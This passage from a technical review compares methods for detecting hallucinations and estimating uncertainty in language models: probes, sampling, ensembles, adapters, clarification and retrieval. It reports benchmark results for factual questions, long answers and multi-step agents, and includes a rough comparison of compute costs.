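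The study doesn't show that a model's consistent errors are undetectable from its internal states, though its authors suspect that some are. It tests which of two quantities the predictions follow more closely, but not whether they can separate right answers from wrong ones that the model gives just as consistently. Tan and colleagues came closer to testing this, and their probes scored 0.69–0.79 on a question set they hadn't been trained on. Those probes read the finished answer and were trained specifically on repeated errors, which may explain the better result. They may also have detected obscure subjects, on which any model is likely to fail.

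### Errors that lead to more errors

An error that would vary if the model answered afresh can persist within one answer, because later sentences tend to be consistent with it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers from Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with up to 32 billion parameters, using Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. Its subtitle, "Hallucinations Snowball Faster in Bigger Language Models", needs careful interpretation.

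The table shows how often a claim was unsupported, depending on whether the claim before it was supported. It includes only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for subjects the model knew nothing about.

| Model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
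| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Larger models make fewer errors both after an earlier error and after a supported claim. The ratio of the first rate to the second rises because the second falls faster. The gap between them also widens, from 6 to 21 percentage points, so an early error matters more in the larger models.

The headline result, that degradation within an answer grows up to 39-fold with model size, is also relative to the answer's start. On one set of prompts, the share of unsupported claims rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end for Qwen3-32B, and from 63% to about 72% for Qwen3-0.6B, so the larger model was more reliable throughout. The smallest models have little room to get worse, especially on biographies, where 97% of Qwen3-0.6B's claims were unsupported at the start.

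Neighbouring claims may both be wrong because they concern the same unfamiliar detail, so these figures don't prove that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti therefore also tested an intervention that, after a first error, compared the token probabilities of the model writing the answer with those of a larger model from the same family, and suppressed tokens on which the two differed by an unusual amount. This removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The intervention kept the average difference between the two models fixed to rule out a simple transfer of knowledge, but the larger model still determined which tokens to suppress. The method also requires a stronger model, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

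Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that began a run of them. These follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common as the errors that began a run. A detector might catch more of them by querying the model about each claim separately, without the preceding text.

### An experiment to decide between the views

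The results limit what changing the rewards in training can achieve. Training can make a model cautious on subjects where someone has checked its answers, even about errors it makes consistently. On other subjects, it seems mainly to teach the model to report how consistently it gives an answer. That should still prevent many guesses about birthdays, but not a wrong treaty date that the model gives consistently.

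The evidence for detecting consistent errors from signals inside the model is somewhat better, at least for probes. But if Yax and colleagues are right, a probe will need new examples of such errors in each new subject. Explicit representations of uncertainty can miss these errors when they are built from adapters on one base model, because the adapters inherit that model's firm beliefs, and so does a credal set made from them. Separately trained models do catch such errors, but this benefit will shrink if models' mistakes keep becoming more alike as the models improve.

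A decisive experiment would use only questions that a model answers the same way in, say, fifty samples and under several rewordings, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that consistency carries almost no information about correctness. Researchers could train the model to state its confidence, train a probe, fine-tune an ensemble of adapters and collect answers from separately built models, all with the same computing budget. They would then compare each method's AUROC on subjects not covered in training. If confidence training or the probe scored well above 0.5, the model would contain a usable signal of its consistent errors. A probe on a second model that reads only the question would show how much of that score comes from recognising hard questions. If only the separately built models did well, the information needed to detect these errors would have to come from outside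 the model.

Whether a model can detect a consistent error may also depend on the error's cause. The model may be wrong because many documents repeat a falsehood, which isn't a hallucination in the strict sense, or because it filled a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. To test this, researchers could train small models on artificial text that repeats some false dates and omits other dates. A probe might detect the dates the model made up but miss the planted ones, because the model may represent a false date repeated a hundred times in the training text the same way it represents a true one.

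## Whether explicit uncertainty is worth its cost

Comparing separately built models can expose some errors that a single model makes consistently, but it requires training, storing and running several models. Bayesian adapters and credal sets also need more computation than reading a token probability or a hidden state. Much of the evidence for such methods comes from their inventors, so comparisons by researchers with no method to promote are a better guide to whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

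### Questions with one right answer

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compared existing methods and proposed none of its own. It used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Its ensemble combined the three models and measured their disagreement by mutual information. On trivia questions with one right answer, the ensemble averaged 0.86 on a score interpreted like AUROC, and semantic entropy averaged 0.82. The ensemble's advantage came from the instruction-tuned models, where it scored 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.78. The two methods were about equal on the base models. A linear probe applied to the question before the model answered averaged 0.69.

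Sampling several answers doesn't always help enough to justify the extra computation. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared about twenty uncertainty scores on three instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. They withheld the most uncertain answers step by step and measured how much the quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is random withholding and 1 is perfect. The scores included the simplest kind, mean token entropy, which averages the entropy of the next-token distributions and needs only one answer.

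| Method | Llama, one right answer | Llama, several | Gemma, one | Gemma, several | Qwen, one | Qwen, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Semantic density | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| CoCoA with token entropy | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
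| Stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

On questions with one right answer, semantic density, which uses several samples, was far better than token entropy for Llama but clearly worse for Qwen. The best sampling method for Gemma and Qwen was CoCoA, developed by some of the same researchers, but it beat token entropy by only 0.04 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen. A developer would have to test several methods on the actual model to know whether sampling helps.

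*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a large benefit for a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on one set of questions. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with further samples, had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the answer. Both had a calibration error of about 29%, so the further samples improved the ranking of answers but not calibration.

### Questions with several right answers

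When several answers are right, as when someone asks for a French city, a spread over meanings no longer indicates ignorance. Tomov and colleagues analyse this case mathematically. They define $p^*$ as the true distribution over answers and $p$ as the model's, and split the total uncertainty as follows:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2 p(y) \;=\; \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

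One of their questions asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimated the true distribution $p^*$ from how often English Wikipedia mentions the relevant fact, which gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model with those probabilities has an entropy of 0.91 bits and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives Elsa 99% and Anna 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits, but its epistemic uncertainty is about 1.29 bits. Entropy therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order of epistemic uncertainty. No other score computed from a model's probabilities $p$ alone can fix this, because the same $p$ could match $p^*$ or be far from it.

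Ensembles have a similar problem. If one member assigns all its probability to Elsa and another assigns all its probability to Anna, their disagreement is at its maximum, but their average is exactly right if the true shares are equal.

The average scores over the six models fell accordingly. MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* are sets of 468 and 2,553 questions for which Tomov and colleagues estimated the true shares:

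| Method | Trivia, one right answer | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The ensemble was best on trivia but at chance on MAQA\*. A method designed for questions with several answers, which puts a model's earlier answers into the prompt, scored only 0.56 and 0.61 on the two new sets.

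These results are weaker evidence about hallucination than they seem, because a model that always answers "Elsa" has high epistemic uncertainty by this definition even though its answer is true. When Goloburda and colleagues accepted any valid answer as correct, the signals kept much of their value. In their table, when several answers were right, semantic entropy's score rose slightly for Llama, stayed level for Qwen and fell for Gemma. The failure that Tomov and colleagues describe matters more when the shares themselves are important, as when a doctor wants to know which of several drugs is the usual choice. Their reference shares are also questionable, because nobody has shown that a model trained on unlimited data would reproduce Wikipedia's frequencies.

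Tomov and colleagues conclude that developers should model uncertainty during training, and mention pair prediction as an example. A second answer provides information that $p$ alone lacks, so their proof doesn't apply to pair prediction. But they didn't test pair prediction, and the ensemble, the explicit method they did test, performed badly. Their results therefore support trying a new kind of training rather than combining existing models.

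### Asking the user or looking it up

The best practical reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is that they call for different actions, as with the Harry Potter question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a clarifying question for ambiguity, and retrieval or handing the decision to someone else for ignorance, but a system can't choose between these actions using a single uncertainty score.

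Current models may need help choosing when to request clarification. Goloburda and colleagues removed a necessary detail from each of 539 questions. One of the resulting questions was which Indo-Aryan language is mainly spoken in "that region". Without instructions to request clarification, Llama responded with a clarifying question in 3.5% of cases, Qwen in 0.7% and Gemma in none. These are small open models, and commercial chatbots may behave differently.

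On a mixture of clear and ambiguous questions, Qwen's stated confidence was the best signal. It scored 0.56, compared with 0.39 for semantic entropy, and required only one short extra response. But Llama's stated confidence scored 0.37, compared with 0.66 for semantic density. Lin and colleagues also cite work in which small probes distinguished questions with no answer from questions that a larger model could answer, so some of this separation may be possible without an ensemble or a Bayesian model.

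### Long answers

A long answer may contain many claims, and a score for the whole answer doesn't show which of them are false. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring each claim by sampling. The simplest method samples more answers to the same prompt, estimates how likely each is to support the claim, and averages the estimates. This method performed as well as or better than more complex ones, including one based on Farquhar and colleagues' technique of turning each claim into a question.

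The simple method can also need less computation. With ten samples and an answer of twenty claims, it requires ten more long answers and 200 checks by a small language model, while the question-based method requires the model to write twenty questions and answer each eleven times. Scoring claims worked better than scoring sentences, and removing low-confidence claims made the answers considerably more factual. Bouchard and colleagues distribute all these methods in their own software, but the more elaborate ones did not do better in the comparison, which included no probes or ensembles.

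Splitting an answer into claims takes extra work. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark in four European languages, notes that the existing methods known to its authors all use a language model or a person for this step. A probe avoids repeated sampling, but *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks didn't systematically separate the choices in training one. That makes it hard to predict whether a probe trained on short answers will work on claims in open-ended text.

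### Agents that take many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents, which plan, use tools and act over many steps. Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the method and the stage of the agent's work. They add unreliable tools, errors that accumulate over steps, and false agreement between agents to ambiguity and ignorance as sources of uncertainty. A Bayesian distribution over a model's parameters doesn't account for errors from a tool or a website.

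Confidence in single steps is also a poor guide to whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. An agent that gives each step a 50% chance is calibrated, but multiplying those chances gives 25%, while the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the true chance that both succeed is zero.

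Lin and colleagues therefore propose comparing an agent's forecasts during a task with the final outcome. They had agents state, at every step, their confidence in the current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared these forecasts with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. The tasks were 300 HotpotQA questions, with up to six steps each, and a simulated household called ALFWorld, with up to 50. The AUROC for predicting success was:

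| Signal | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken was the best predictor of success, because failing agents tend to use up their step budget while successful ones finish early. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance. On HotpotQA, forecasts from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its runs better than the step count did, but were badly calibrated. All four agents were overconfident late in a task. Qwen2.5-32B underestimated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overestimated it by 32 at the sixth. Averaging over all steps partly hides both errors.

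Lin and colleagues state that this is not a ranking of methods, and they ran no sampling, probe or Bayesian method. The step count is still a useful minimum standard for such methods, since it requires no extra computation. Lin and colleagues also found no paper in their collection that tested whether probes trained on factual questions can predict if an agent's actions are correct.

An agent's warning also has to come early. In ALFWorld, the first error came on average about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and the agents stated about 85% confidence in their action at that step. Fewer than about one in ten of those runs succeeded.

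### A worked comparison of costs

Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters and writes answers of 100 tokens. A common rule of thumb is that a network needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about six to train on one. Training an adapter takes about four, because the main weights stay fixed. Measured in units of one ordinary answer, and ignoring the prompt, the costs are roughly:

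| Method | Extra computation per answer | Extra training | Extra memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Almost none | 1,000 answers, which someone must mark | 16 kB |
| Sixteen samples | 16 answers (1,600 forward passes) | None | None |
| Five adapters | 4 answers (400 forward passes) | 100,000 answers | 60 MB |
| Retrained architecture | Depends on the design | 60 billion answers | Depends on the design |

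The adapter row assumes a million training tokens and 6 million weights per adapter, and the last row assumes two trillion tokens of pretraining. Some methods need further computation. Semantic entropy requires comparing the samples by meaning, and the credal-set system has to search for alternative answers.

Retraining a model takes a lot of computation, as much as drawing sixteen extra samples for each of 3.75 billion questions. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach that number in four days. For a developer who is about to train a new model anyway, the added computation would be only the difference between the two designs. For a large company, computation is probably a smaller concern than the risk that an untested design makes an expensive model worse at everything else.

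The compute needed for sampling grows quickly for agents, since sixteen samples at each of 50 steps means 800 extra generations. Lin and colleagues add that repeating whole runs may be impossible, because a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment. Fewer samples may be enough for single answers. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) reports competitive results with two extra samples where some rival methods needed up to sixteen, though this result comes from the method's inventors.

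### Spending the computation on search

By the same rule of thumb, the model could read about 1,600 tokens of retrieved text, or two to three pages, with the computation needed for sixteen samples. If those pages contain the missing fact, the model can answer correctly, whereas sampling only shows that it should withhold a wrong answer. In the test by Kossen and colleagues, giving Llama-2-7B passages that contained the answers tripled its accuracy. That is the best case for search, because real results may be irrelevant or wrong. An agent that trusts a wrong document can also carry the error into later steps.

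Kang and colleagues consider it a significant advantage that uncertainty methods need no external source. This matters when there is nothing to look up, or when the data are too private to send to a search service.

Uncertainty estimation and search work well together if the uncertainty signal takes little compute. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that answers directly when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise uses tools, which avoids unnecessary calls. If a probe sends 30% of questions to search, the average compute spent on searching is 70% lower than if every question were searched. Drawing sixteen samples would be a poor way to make the same decision, since it can take as much compute as reading the documents.

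### Scale and adoption

Most tests of explicit designs on language models have used small models. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph built their adapter ensembles on a model with 13 billion parameters, and the credal-set tests used models with up to 9 billion. The largest model in Tomov and colleagues' ensemble has 14 billion. Hamidieh and colleagues checked a 32-billion-parameter model against smaller ones, a method that required no retraining.

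Lin and colleagues write that deployed systems tend to use signals that take little compute, such as stated confidence and probes. They also discuss a proposal for every component of an agent to report a Bayesian posterior, but they found no system that implements it in the papers they collected. Those papers were published up to July 2026, so they can't show what companies use internally.

Results from small models may overstate what adapters would add to a frontier model, because more of a larger model's errors are consistent ones that its adapters would share. Alternatives that take less compute, such as stated confidence, may also improve with scale. In tests by Goloburda and colleagues, stated confidence was much more useful for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, although the two models differ in more than size.
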